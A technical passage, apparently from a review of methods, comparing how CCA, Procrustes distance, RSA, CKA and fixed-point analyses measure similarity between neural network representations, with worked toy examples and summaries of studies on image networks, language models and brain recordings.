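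Convolutional image networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, often have more units in a layer than there are images in the training set. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten such networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer in the same position. The mean canonical correlation identified the right layer 1.4% of the time, SVCCA 9.9%, projection-weighted CCA 11.1% and linear regression 45.4%. Guessing among roughly ten layers would do about as well as the versions of CCA. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), explained in the next section, reached 99.3%.

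CCA did much better on transformers trained to translate from English to German. The mean canonical correlation was right in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on where in each layer the activity came from, and CKA had no consistent advantage. This is probably partly because the comparison used 75,804 tokens, far more than a layer has units. The poor scores on image networks are therefore not a good reason to dismiss CCA for sequence models, where tokens are plentiful.

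CCA also faces an objection that more data would not answer. Networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree in their largest principal components, and gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along directions of high variance. Because CCA ignores stretching, it gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their largest components and to two that agree only in their smallest. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a measure should ignore rotations and overall size, but not stretching. This is a good argument for comparing what training produced, but it is less convincing for comparing algorithms, since Q computes parity in the same way whether its third unit's activations are large or tiny.

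### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance keeps the information about scale. It starts with the same two matrices and centres them. It then divides each by its Frobenius norm, so that both have size 1, and adds columns of zeros to the narrower one. The next step is the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ. The best rotation or reflection of X is R = UVᵀ, and the sum of the singular values is the cosine of the angle between the aligned matrices:

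cos θ = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …

To see why, expand the squared mismatch:

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms don't depend on R, so the best R maximizes the last trace. Substituting the decomposition turns that trace into the sum of zᵢᵢsᵢ, where Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is orthogonal, so its entries can't exceed 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity matrix, which happens when R = UVᵀ.

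An angle of 0° means the two sets of states have the same shape, and 90° means no unit of one network correlates with any unit of the other. The distance left after alignment is √(2 − 2 cos θ), so it contains the same information as the angle. Researchers who care about overall size can skip dividing by the norm.

For P and Q the calculation takes one line. P has norm 2, Q has norm 2√(1 + g²), and before scaling the only nonzero entry of XᵀY is 4g. Therefore

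cos θ = 4g / (2 · 2√(1 + g²)) = g/√(1 + g²)

The table also gives the angle between Q and its own version at gain 0, whose cosine is 1/√(1 + g²).

| Gain of Q | CCA with P | Procrustes cosine with P | Angle to P | Angle to Q at gain 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90° | 0° |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 63° | 27° |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 45° |
| 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 27° | 63° |

At every gain, Q is conjugate to its gain-0 version and not to P. Yet at gain 2, the Procrustes angle is 63° between Q and its gain-0 version but only 27° between Q and P. Separately trained networks are unlikely to reach an angle of exactly zero, so a test needs a looser threshold, and any threshold that accepts the two versions of Q also accepts P and Q. CCA does not distinguish the two pairs at any gain above 0, because the mean canonical correlation is 1 for both.

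### What the triangle inequality adds

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, put both measures into one family, called shape metrics. They show that CCA amounts to whitening the two matrices and then solving the Procrustes problem. If the networks have equal numbers of units, the resulting cosine is the mean canonical correlation. Partial whitening gives measures between the two. Replacing the rotations with reorderings of the units gives a stricter measure that matches units one to one.

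A shape metric is symmetric, is zero only for networks that count as equivalent, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Many researchers have used one minus a similarity score as a distance, which can break the inequality. P and the two versions of Q, at gain 1 and gain 0, are an example. One minus the Procrustes cosine is 0.29 between P and Q at gain 1 and 0.29 between the two versions of Q, but it is 1 between P and Q at gain 0, far more than the sum of 0.59. The corresponding angles are 45°, 45° and 90°, which just satisfy the inequality.

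The triangle inequality holds for shape metrics because rotations preserve distances and two rotations in a row make another rotation. Rotating A onto B and then B onto C gives one way of aligning A with C, and the best alignment is at least as close. General linear maps change distances, so this argument fails for them unless the states are whitened first.

Violations also occur in real data. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain, using one minus the Procrustes cosine, and found that 17 of the 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation. About 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks were also involved in one. Grouping the brain regions with a proper metric gave a noticeably different tree. Violations matter most for methods such as clustering and nearest-neighbour search, which assume that two items close to a third are fairly close to each other.

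The triangle inequality only partly fixes the lack of transitivity described earlier for similarity scores with a threshold. If A is within 10° of B and B is within 10° of C, then A is within 20° of C, but A and C can still fail a 10° test.

Proper distances make large surveys possible. Williams and colleagues placed 2,000 image networks in an ordinary space with a few dozen dimensions or fewer, where the distances between points were close to the shape distances. A network's position predicted its accuracy moderately well, even when they used only the first layer, which had the same design in every network. Predicting a network's accuracy does not identify its algorithm, though, and Williams and colleagues warn that the geometry of the states may be only loosely tied to the algorithm.

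### Noisy responses

The comparisons so far assume that each input produces a single state. In a brain, or in an artificial network that uses randomness, the same input produces a somewhat different state each time. Researchers usually average over repeats, which discards this variation.

Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, keep it. They treat the response to each input as a cloud of states and look for the one rotation that brings the clouds of the two networks closest together, averaged over all inputs. One way to measure the distance between two clouds is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to move one onto the other, as if they were piles of earth. If the clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the squared distance is

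‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + min_U ‖Σ₁^(1/2) − Σ₂^(1/2)U‖²

where U ranges over the orthogonal matrices. The first term compares the average responses and the second compares the size and orientation of the noise. Without noise, the measure reduces to Procrustes distance. Changing the weights of the two terms shows how much each contributes.

Duong and colleagues tested this on 99 artificial two-unit networks that had identical average responses to five inputs and differed only in the strength and correlation of their noise. They then gave each network a random rotation. CCA, RSA and CKA could not recover the differences in noise. The new distance recovered the whole grid of noise settings, but only with both terms, because a rotation by 90° turns a positive noise correlation into a negative one. In recordings from 31 mice, the animals differed more in noise than in average response when they saw striped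 patterns, and less when they saw natural scenes.

Noise can reveal differences between sequence models that their average states don't show. Without noise, a version of P that corrects small errors in its state has the same states as a version that doesn't. If a little noise enters at every step, errors build up in the version that doesn't correct them, so its clouds spread out as the string gets longer. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* applies the same metrics to noisy activity over time, and uses the average path and the fluctuations around it to separate the effects of a network's own connections from those of outside input. A geometric measure can therefore pick up some information about the rule of motion, although it never estimates that rule.

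### Limited samples and the choice of inputs

The true Procrustes angle depends on every input a network might receive, but an experiment uses only some of them. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, show that the standard estimate from a limited sample makes dissimilar networks look too similar. With many units and few inputs, the best rotation partly fits coincidences in the sample. These accidental correlations add to the estimated similarity instead of canceling out, because singular values are never negative.

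They guarantee, roughly, that the error in the squared distance, per unit, shrinks in proportion to N/√M, where N is the number of units and M the number of inputs. Halving the error takes four times as many inputs. Keeping the error the same with twice as many units may also take four times as many inputs, and they construct a case in which it takes at least twice as many. The error also depends on how many dimensions the activity effectively fills, so a survey that uses too few inputs may find differences between networks that really reflect dimensionality.

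They propose another estimator that is less biased but more variable. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, they compared groups of 40 neurons from the same animal. With 400 images, the confidence interval for the cosine covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. With about 2,800 images, it narrowed to about 0.25 to 0.75. The standard estimator was still more accurate when the true similarity was 1.

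Williams and colleagues found that measures with more flexible alignments need more inputs to give stable estimates. CCA allows more flexible alignments than Procrustes distance, so it is less reliable with small samples.

P and Q have only four states, so it is easy to cover them all, but the mix of inputs still affects the scores. Suppose an experimenter uses only the four strings of two digits and records the final state. The count is then never 3, and half the strings have a count of 1. At gain 0, Q's second unit is now 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones, so the canonical correlation with P rises from 0 to 1. At gain 1, the Procrustes cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.85. Collecting more two-digit strings would leave both numbers unchanged, so these increases are not due to sampling error.

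### When the last layer only restates the outputs

A high score may also say nothing beyond the fact that two models behave alike. Most language models and classifiers finish in the same way. They turn the input x into a final representation f(x), a vector of M numbers, and compare it with a vector u(y) for each possible output y. The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · u(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x) · u(y′))

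Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models have final representations of equal size and give the same probabilities for every input and output, then an invertible linear map relates those representations. Results about how far a model's behaviour determines its internal quantities are called identifiability results.

The proof takes two outputs a and b and divides their probabilities. The denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is (u(a) − u(b)) · f(x). Since the probabilities agree, this number is the same in both models. Repeating this for M pairs of outputs gives M linear equations:

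Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

The columns of L and L′ are the differences between output vectors in the two models. If both matrices are invertible, we can solve for one representation as a linear function of the other. This requirement is called the diversity condition, and meeting it takes at least M + 1 possible outputs whose vectors point in sufficiently varied directions. Language models usually have far more tokens than that. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and final representations with around a thousand dimensions.

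Under the theorem's conditions, the output probabilities determine the final representation up to an invertible linear map, and CCA is unaffected by such maps. The CCA score at the last layer therefore depends only on the two models' output probabilities and the chosen inputs, so it provides no evidence about the algorithm beyond what a complete table of outputs would provide. Procrustes distance can still vary when the outputs agree, but only because it is sensitive to stretching of the representation that the output vectors undo.

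P and Q are a small example of this. The output Q computes from its circle is exactly P's state. Comparing P and Q at that output would give a perfect score on every measure in this section, even though the states that led to it are not conjugate.

The theorem covers only the final representation, and the evidence suggests that this restriction matters. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Under SVCCA, the models' last layers were much more similar than any of the three earlier layers tested. If two language models are most similar in their last layers, shared behaviour may fully explain that similarity.

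Trained models never have exactly the same output probabilities, however, and near agreement guarantees much less. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard comparison of two sets of probabilities that gives little weight to unlikely outputs. The paper proves that this divergence can be as small as we like while the models' final representations remain far from linearly related.

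In a two-dimensional version of their construction, the output vectors point in different directions around a circle, and each input's representation lies closest to the vector of its correct answer. A second model has the same answers in a different order around the circle. As the output vectors grow longer, both models assign nearly all the probability to the correct answer, so the divergence approaches zero. But for some reorderings, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. The models still rank the wrong answers differently, but the probabilities of those answers are too small to affect the divergence.

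Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar reordering in two image classifiers trained from different starting weights. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one classifier, and between cars and horses in the other. Their test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55, so similar performance does not guarantee similar representations. This example does not illustrate the theorem, because the divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, which is not small.

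A stricter comparison of outputs can guarantee that final representations are similar. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and outputs, so that even very unlikely outputs count. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the final representations, after a linear change of coordinates, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of values in each representation. The dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M). For the smallest GPT-2, where M is 768, this threshold is about 0.00065. The image classifiers were not close enough for the bound to apply. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had both smaller distances and more similar representations, so the relationship may extend beyond the range that the theorem covers. No comparable result exists for earlier layers, and Nielsen and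 colleagues describe finding one as an open problem.

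## Comparing distances between states: RSA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare two networks without aligning their states. For each network, they build a table comparing its states for every pair of inputs, and the table's size does not depend on how many units the network has. The review *Representational geometry* calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick" because it avoids having to work out which units correspond.

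### Two tables from one activation matrix

At gain 1, the states of Q for counts 0 to 3 are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1). RSA turns them into a representational dissimilarity matrix, which records how far apart each pair of states is. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* defines the basic type as symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal. A popular distance is the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between the two states' coordinates. For counts 0 and 1 this is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

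CKA starts from a kernel matrix, which records how similar each pair of states is. In linear CKA, the most common version, each entry is the dot product of two states. For counts 0 and 1 this is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The full tables for Q are:

| Count | Squared distance to 0, 1, 2, 3 | Dot product with 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 6, 4, 6 | 2, −1, 0, −1 |
| 1 | 6, 0, 6, 4 | −1, 2, −1, 0 |
| 2 | 4, 6, 0, 6 | 0, −1, 2, −1 |
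| 3 | 6, 4, 6, 0 | −1, 0, −1, 2 |

P's tables are simpler. For two counts with the same parity, the squared distance is 0 and the dot product is 1. For all other pairs, they are 4 and −1.

CKA compares two kernel matrices by their cosine, which is 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other. If X and Y are the centred activation matrices, the kernel matrices are XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Kornblith and colleagues show that the cosine between them can be written in terms of units instead of inputs:

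CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products, taken across the inputs, between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. CKA therefore doesn't require matching individual units. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 only if the two sets of centred states differ by at most a rotation or reflection and a change of overall size. Procrustes distance is zero under the same condition, so the two measures differ only in how they score imperfect matches.

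Centring is essential here. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, developed the centred score to choose kernels for learning algorithms. In their example, points at −1 have the label −1 and points at +1 have the label +1, so the positions predict the labels perfectly. But with a kernel that adds 1 to every dot product, the uncentred score is only 0.71 when the two groups are equally large, and it changes with their proportions. The centred score is always 1.

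### When RSA and CKA agree

RSA and CKA come from different research communities, and their usual versions give different numbers. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that centring accounts for the difference when both methods use the cosine. The squared distance between states i and j depends on the kernel matrix K as follows:

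Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

To centre a table, we subtract each row's mean and each column's mean, then add back the overall mean. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centring removes both and leaves −2 times the centred kernel matrix. Both networks have the same factor of −2, so it cancels in the cosine. In the table above, centring subtracts 4 from each distance. The first row becomes −4, 2, 0, 2, which is −2 times the first row of dot products.

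Typical versions of RSA do not centre the distance tables. Distances are never negative, so two uncentred tables always show some similarity. Williams gives an example with three inputs and two units in which CKA is 0 and uncentred RSA is about 1/3, the lowest value that any three points in a plane can produce.

Many researchers compare dissimilarity tables by correlation instead of cosine, which can change the result completely. The tables for P and Q each have only two different off-diagonal values, one for pairs of equal parity and one for the other pairs. The correlation is therefore either 1 or −1, depending on whether the larger value falls on the same pairs in both tables.

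| Gain of Q | CKA with P | Uncentred RSA with P, cosine | RSA with P, correlation | CKA with Q at gain 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.58 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.73 | −1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.17 |

At gain 1, correlation-based RSA gives P and Q a perfect score, although they are not conjugate. Q at gain 1 is conjugate to Q at gain 0, but RSA gives that pair −1, the lowest possible score.

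The choice of version also matters for real recordings. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, adjusted artificial data to find which pairs of scores can occur together. CKA was mostly independent of both uncentred RSA and correlation-based RSA, so a high CKA score did not guarantee a high RSA score, or vice versa. Once they centred the distance tables and used the cosine, RSA and CKA agreed, as Williams's result requires.

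The equivalence extends to nonlinear kernels. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel replaces the dot product with exp(−d²/ℓ), where d is the distance between two states and ℓ sets the scale. Using this kernel corresponds to a version of RSA in which differences among large distances have little effect, so the result depends mostly on which states are close together. Kornblith and colleagues found that the RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and most later work has used the linear one.

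### Why CKA follows the variance

For P and Q, the CKA formula reduces to

CKA = g² / √(0.5 + g⁴)

Q's transition rule and output are the same at every gain, so CKA changes only because the third unit's share of the variance changes. As that share rises from 20% at gain 0.5 to 80% at gain 2, CKA rises from 0.33 to 0.98.

The reason is clearest when we write CKA in terms of principal components:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

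Here λᵢ is the variance of the first network's i-th component, μⱼ is the variance of the second network's j-th component, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two components. Each match is weighted by the product of the two variances. If one shared component has ten times the variance of another in both networks, it counts about a hundred times as much.

Cloos and colleagues derive how similarity scores change when we replace one component of a dataset with noise of equal variance. If λᵢ is the variance of component i and we replace component k, CKA between the original and altered data falls by about λₖ²/Σλᵢ², while the Procrustes cosine falls by about λₖ/Σλᵢ. If one component has 90% of the variance and another has 10%, replacing the smaller one reduces the Procrustes cosine to about 0.90, an angle of 26°, but reduces CKA only to about 0.99. These formulas closely matched the scores when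 Cloos and colleagues altered real neural recordings in this way.

At gain 1, the Procrustes angle from Q to P equals the angle from Q to its gain-0 version. Under CKA, Q is more similar to P than to its gain-0 version at any gain above 0.84. CKA therefore ranks the wrong pair as more similar at a lower gain than Procrustes distance does.

Low-variance components of a network's activity are often noise, but the network may need one of them. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment from *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021). Removing low-variance components made it much harder for simple classifiers to extract information from the activity, but barely changed the CKA score.

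### Raising the score of random data

Cloos and colleagues first trained recurrent networks on tasks that monkeys had performed and compared the networks with recordings from the monkeys' brains. The networks' ranking depended on which similarity measure was used, and so did whether most of them beat a simple baseline, such as the similarity between two halves of the recorded neurons. To find out what a high score requires, the researchers then removed the networks from the comparison.

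Cloos and colleagues took recordings from five studies of monkeys. In two, the monkeys judged either the colour or the direction of moving dots, depending on a cue. The other three involved reaching for targets, viewing objects, and viewing textures. For each set of recordings, they created a table of random numbers of the same shape and adjusted the numbers by gradient descent to raise one similarity score until it was close to 1. Along the way, they tested how well a simple classifier could read task variables, such as whether the cue called for colour or direction, from the artificial data.

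A score near 1 did not guarantee that the artificial data contained this information. In one of the two dot experiments, which used recordings from the frontal eye field, artificial data with near-maximal CKA still encoded the cue less well than the recordings did. Ordinary linear regression had the same problem. Testing the regression on held-out conditions and penalising large weights did not always solve it.

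They also found no common threshold for a good score. They looked for the score at which the artificial data contained about 90% of the task information in the recordings. In the other dot experiment, with recordings from the prefrontal cortex, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. Even for a single measure, Procrustes, where 1 is a perfect match, a score of 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal recordings, but the frontal eye field required more than 0.8. A CKA of 0.8 therefore means little without a reference point from the same measure and data.

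Under every measure, the artificial data acquired the largest principal component first. It acquired smaller components at moderate scores under Procrustes distance, but only at high scores under CKA. Replacing the recordings with random data that had the same variances produced nearly the same pattern, so the variances largely determine which components the artificial data has acquired at a given score. Taking the arccosine of CKA, which turns it into a proper distance, made it somewhat more sensitive to small components.

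They also mapped which combinations of scores are possible by aiming for chosen pairs. On the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA could occur with a much lower Procrustes score. They report this for one dataset and do not prove it in general. If it holds more widely, computing CKA after finding a high Procrustes score provides little further evidence, while computing Procrustes distance after finding a high CKA can reveal a difference.

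The experiment is limited because the artificial data never had to perform a task, whereas a network that solves the dot task must represent the cue somehow. The order in which components appear may also depend partly on gradient descent, as Cloos and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the experiment shows that data can reach a CKA near 1 while poorly encoding a variable the task depends on. Cloos and colleagues also treated each time step as a separate row, so their scores ignored the order of the steps.

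### Changing CKA without changing the function

CKA can also be low when two networks do the same thing. Davari and colleagues consider a copy of a network in which some of the states have moved a distance c in one direction, while a fraction ρ of the states have stayed in place. They prove that as c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √d

where m is the mean of the states that stayed in place, E‖x‖² is the mean squared length of all the original states, and d is their effective number of dimensions. The limit does not depend on the direction of the move. If the weights of the next layer are at right angles to that direction, the move has no effect on the output.

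Raising Q's gain is a move of this kind, because it moves the two even counts away from the two odd ones, apart from an overall shift that centring removes. Q computes its output from the circle alone, so the output doesn't change. In the gain-0 version, the two odd counts lie on opposite sides of the centre, so m is zero. By the theorem, CKA should therefore approach zero as the gain grows, and it has already fallen to 0.17 at gain 2.

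The theorem also applies when only one state moves. In a large dataset, the limit is then usually tiny, so a single extreme input can make two otherwise identical sets of states look unrelated. Davari and colleagues confirmed this on an image classifier's responses to 10,000 images, although they had to move one response a long way. Moving the responses to an entire class of images reduced CKA much faster, even though the same linear classifier could still sort more than 90% of the images correctly before and after the move.

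They then manipulated CKA directly by retraining an image classifier to keep its original outputs while its layers reached chosen CKA scores with one another. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all layers score as similar, and to 85.4% when they made the layers score as different as possible. They also made the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network whose layers scored as similar, training had moved part of one class far from everything else, much like the moves in the theorem.

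Davari and colleagues do not think this invalidates CKA, since many applications may never encounter such changes. But some of these changes arise without manipulation. Davari and colleagues cite work which found that a few dominant inputs produced the high CKA between later layers of very large networks. They advise particular caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models. Deliberate manipulation also matters for a certificate, because a developer could train a model to pass.

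### Too few inputs

When there are few inputs and many units, the standard CKA formula gives high similarity scores even to unrelated random states. Each diagonal entry of a kernel matrix compares an input with itself, so it is always positive and often large. Random states with many units are nearly at right angles to one another, so the other entries are comparatively small. Two unrelated kernel matrices then look alike because both are mostly diagonal.

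Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of two independent random matrices with N inputs and p and q units. It simplifies to

√( p/(p + N + 1) · q/(q + N + 1) )

The CKA score for pure noise is about 0.5 if both networks have as many units as there are inputs, and 0.91 if they have ten times as many. For two language models with 4,096 units in a layer and one recorded state for each of 500 prompts, pure noise would score 0.89. The bias is usually smaller for real activity, which is concentrated in fewer directions.

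The correction they recommend sets the diagonal to zero and changes the centring to suit. For an n × n kernel matrix with entries aᵢⱼ, each entry off the diagonal becomes

aᵢⱼ − (sum of row i)/(n − 2) − (sum of column j)/(n − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((n − 1)(n − 2))

The corrected score can be negative. It stayed near zero in comparisons between a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units and other random matrices with up to 250,000 units.

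Murphy and colleagues then compared two image-recognition networks with human brain scans. As a control, they shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the images. Shuffling hardly changed the uncorrected score, but the corrected score was near zero for shuffled scans and slightly positive for correctly ordered ones. Only the corrected score reproduced the established finding that early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, the uncorrected score was high but the corrected score showed no similarity. Shuffling the inputs of one network is an equally easy control for comparisons between sequence models.

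The correction is meant for random samples of inputs. P and Q have only four distinct states, so a table with one row for each state is complete and nothing needs to be estimated. Applying the correction to that table would raise their score at gain 1 from 0.82 to exactly 1.

The corrected score is still not completely unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, and that the same is true of squared Procrustes distance. They study the distance between the two centred kernels instead of their cosine:

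CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

Here K and L are the centred kernels, scaled by the number of units, and ⟨K, L⟩ averages the product of their entries over pairs of inputs. This quantity does have an unbiased estimator, which leaves out every term in which the same input or the same neuron appears twice. Xiong and colleagues prove that its variance is less than

C (CKD² · ε + ε²), with ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂

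where M is the number of inputs, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. The rate doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs have, so complex inputs such as natural images need not require vastly more data than simple ones. The estimate is also more precise when the two networks are similar.

They recommend using roughly equal numbers of inputs and neurons. With 100 of each, ε is 0.03. Increasing only the inputs to 10,000 would reduce it to 0.02, but doubling both numbers would reduce it to 0.015. Tests on random networks, trained image classifiers and recordings from two monkeys supported this advice. It matters most for brain recordings, because in an artificial network we can record every unit and only the inputs are a sample. Unlike CKA, this distance changes when one network's activity doubles, which is a drawback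 if the overall size of the activity is irrelevant to the comparison.

### Symmetric inputs

Even with unlimited data, RSA and CKA can find a difference between two networks whose codes differ only in an arbitrary choice of starting point. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, demonstrate this with inputs that are directions on a circle. Four neurons have preferred directions 90° apart, and each responds according to

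h(x) = max(0, cos(x − θ))

where x is the input direction and θ is the neuron's preferred direction. Nothing determines where the first preferred direction should lie, so two networks can differ by an offset φ that affects all four neurons equally.

Suppose we test both networks with the directions 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If φ is 0°, each input activates one neuron, and the dot product of any two different states is zero. If φ is 45°, each input activates two neurons at 0.71, and neighbouring inputs share one of them, so the dot product of their states is 0.5. In general, this dot product is sin φ · cos φ, and the other entries of the kernel matrix don't depend on φ. CKA between the two networks is 0.82, exactly the score of P and Q at gain 1.

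Over all directions, the two networks pass through the same set of states, but the inputs that produce a given state differ by 45° between them. A readout that rotates its answer by 45° recovers the input equally well. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove this for any symmetry of the inputs, provided that inputs related by the symmetry are equally common, transforming an input transforms the correct answer in the same way, and the measure of error is unaffected by the transformation. The average error then stays the same because changing the offset only changes which input has which error.

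Shifting the inputs leaves the kernel matrix unchanged for every set of inputs only if some rotation or reflection of the states has the same effect as the shift. A network that places its inputs around a circle meets this condition, but the four neurons do not, because each stops responding when the input is more than 90° from its preferred direction.

More neurons make the effect smaller. With neurons of this width, the dot product, scaled so that identical states score 1, varies over a range of (2/n)·tan(π/n) when the number of neurons n is a multiple of four. This is 0.5 for four neurons and about 0.025 for sixteen. But a large network can still behave like a small one. In some training runs, fifteen neurons clustered around four directions, and in others, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons. The offset also drifted as training continued, so a network could look different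 from an earlier version of itself while doing the task equally well.

The effect also appeared with images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct one handwritten Japanese character, shown at 180 angles. CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew, with a correlation of −0.91. A network's offset had no clear relation to its reconstruction error.

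If some directions differ from others in the task, for example because characters are usually upright, the offset matters and a measure should detect it. Modular addition is closer to the symmetric case, since adding one to an input always adds one to the answer. Two networks trained on it could therefore differ by an offset that does not affect how they add, though the effect should be small if each has many units with evenly spread phases. To exclude such differences from a comparison, the experimenter needs a measure that ignores the symmetry, and generally has to know the symmetry in advance to design one.

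## How the geometric measures fare on networks whose function or dynamics are known

Small recurrent networks are good test cases for geometric measures because researchers can often work out their dynamics without a similarity score. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this on a large scale in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They used four recurrent architectures, one plain ("vanilla") and three with gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. They combined each architecture with two nonlinear functions (ReLU and tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1), three network sizes and four penalties on large weights. This gave 96 configurations, each with 30 random starts, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

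There were three tasks. In the flip-flop task, a network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and must keep reporting the latest pulse on each. In the sine-wave task, it receives a constant number and must produce an oscillation whose frequency depends on that number. In context-dependent integration, it receives two noisy streams and a cue, and must report the running total of the cued stream.

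### Fixed points and their graphs

A fixed point is a state that the network's rule leaves unchanged while the input is constant:

F(h\*, x\*) = h\*

Here F is the rule that produces the next state, h\* is the fixed point and x\* is the constant input. A computer finds fixed points by adjusting a trial state until one step barely changes it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also counted "slow points", which move very little over the length of the task.

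For example, a single unit that follows h → tanh(2h) has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. Each step doubles a small deviation from 0, so that point is unstable. Each step shrinks a small deviation from ±0.96 to about a sixth of its size, so those two points are stable and can store one bit. In a larger network, these factors are replaced by the Jacobian, a table of how each unit's next value depends on each unit's current value. A fixed point is unstable in any direction whose eigenvalue has a size above 1.

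In the flip-flop task, the networks had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the three bits, at the corners of a rough cube. Saddle points lay between them, unstable in one, two or three directions, and steered the state towards a corner. If the three bits were fully independent, each with two stable values and an unstable one between them, there would be 3³ = 27 fixed points (8 corners, 12 edge points, 6 face points and the centre).

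Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned this structure into a graph with one node for each fixed point. They started the network near each point 100 times and recorded where it went. They weighted the arrow from one node to another by the proportion of runs that went from the first point to the second. To compare two networks, they ordered each network's nodes by the outputs those nodes produce and measured the distance between the two tables of weights.

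A conjugacy maps fixed points to fixed points, so two networks with different numbers of them under the same constant input cannot be conjugate. When the input is zero, every state of P and Q is a fixed point, so P has two and Q has four, whatever Q's gain. Counting fixed points therefore distinguishes P from Q, which CCA, Procrustes distance and CKA could not do reliably. But two networks with the same graph aren't necessarily conjugate. Any network that holds one of four values while its input is zero could have the same four isolated nodes as Q, however it responds to an input of one.

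### Geometry grouped by architecture

SVCCA scores grouped the networks by architecture and activation function in all three tasks, and CKA gave similar groupings. The fixed-point graphs from the flip-flop task varied much less and did not group by architecture or activation function. In the sine-wave task, every network had a single fixed point for each input frequency, with a pair of complex eigenvalues whose angle roughly matched that frequency.

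In another comparison, Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed the inputs of the integration task to trained and untrained vanilla networks. Under SVCCA, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more similar to each other than either was to tanh networks. The choice of activation function therefore affected the score more than whether the network could do the task. A high SVCCA score between two trained networks is weak evidence of a shared algorithm if an untrained network would score just as high, so untrained networks with the same architecture are a useful control.

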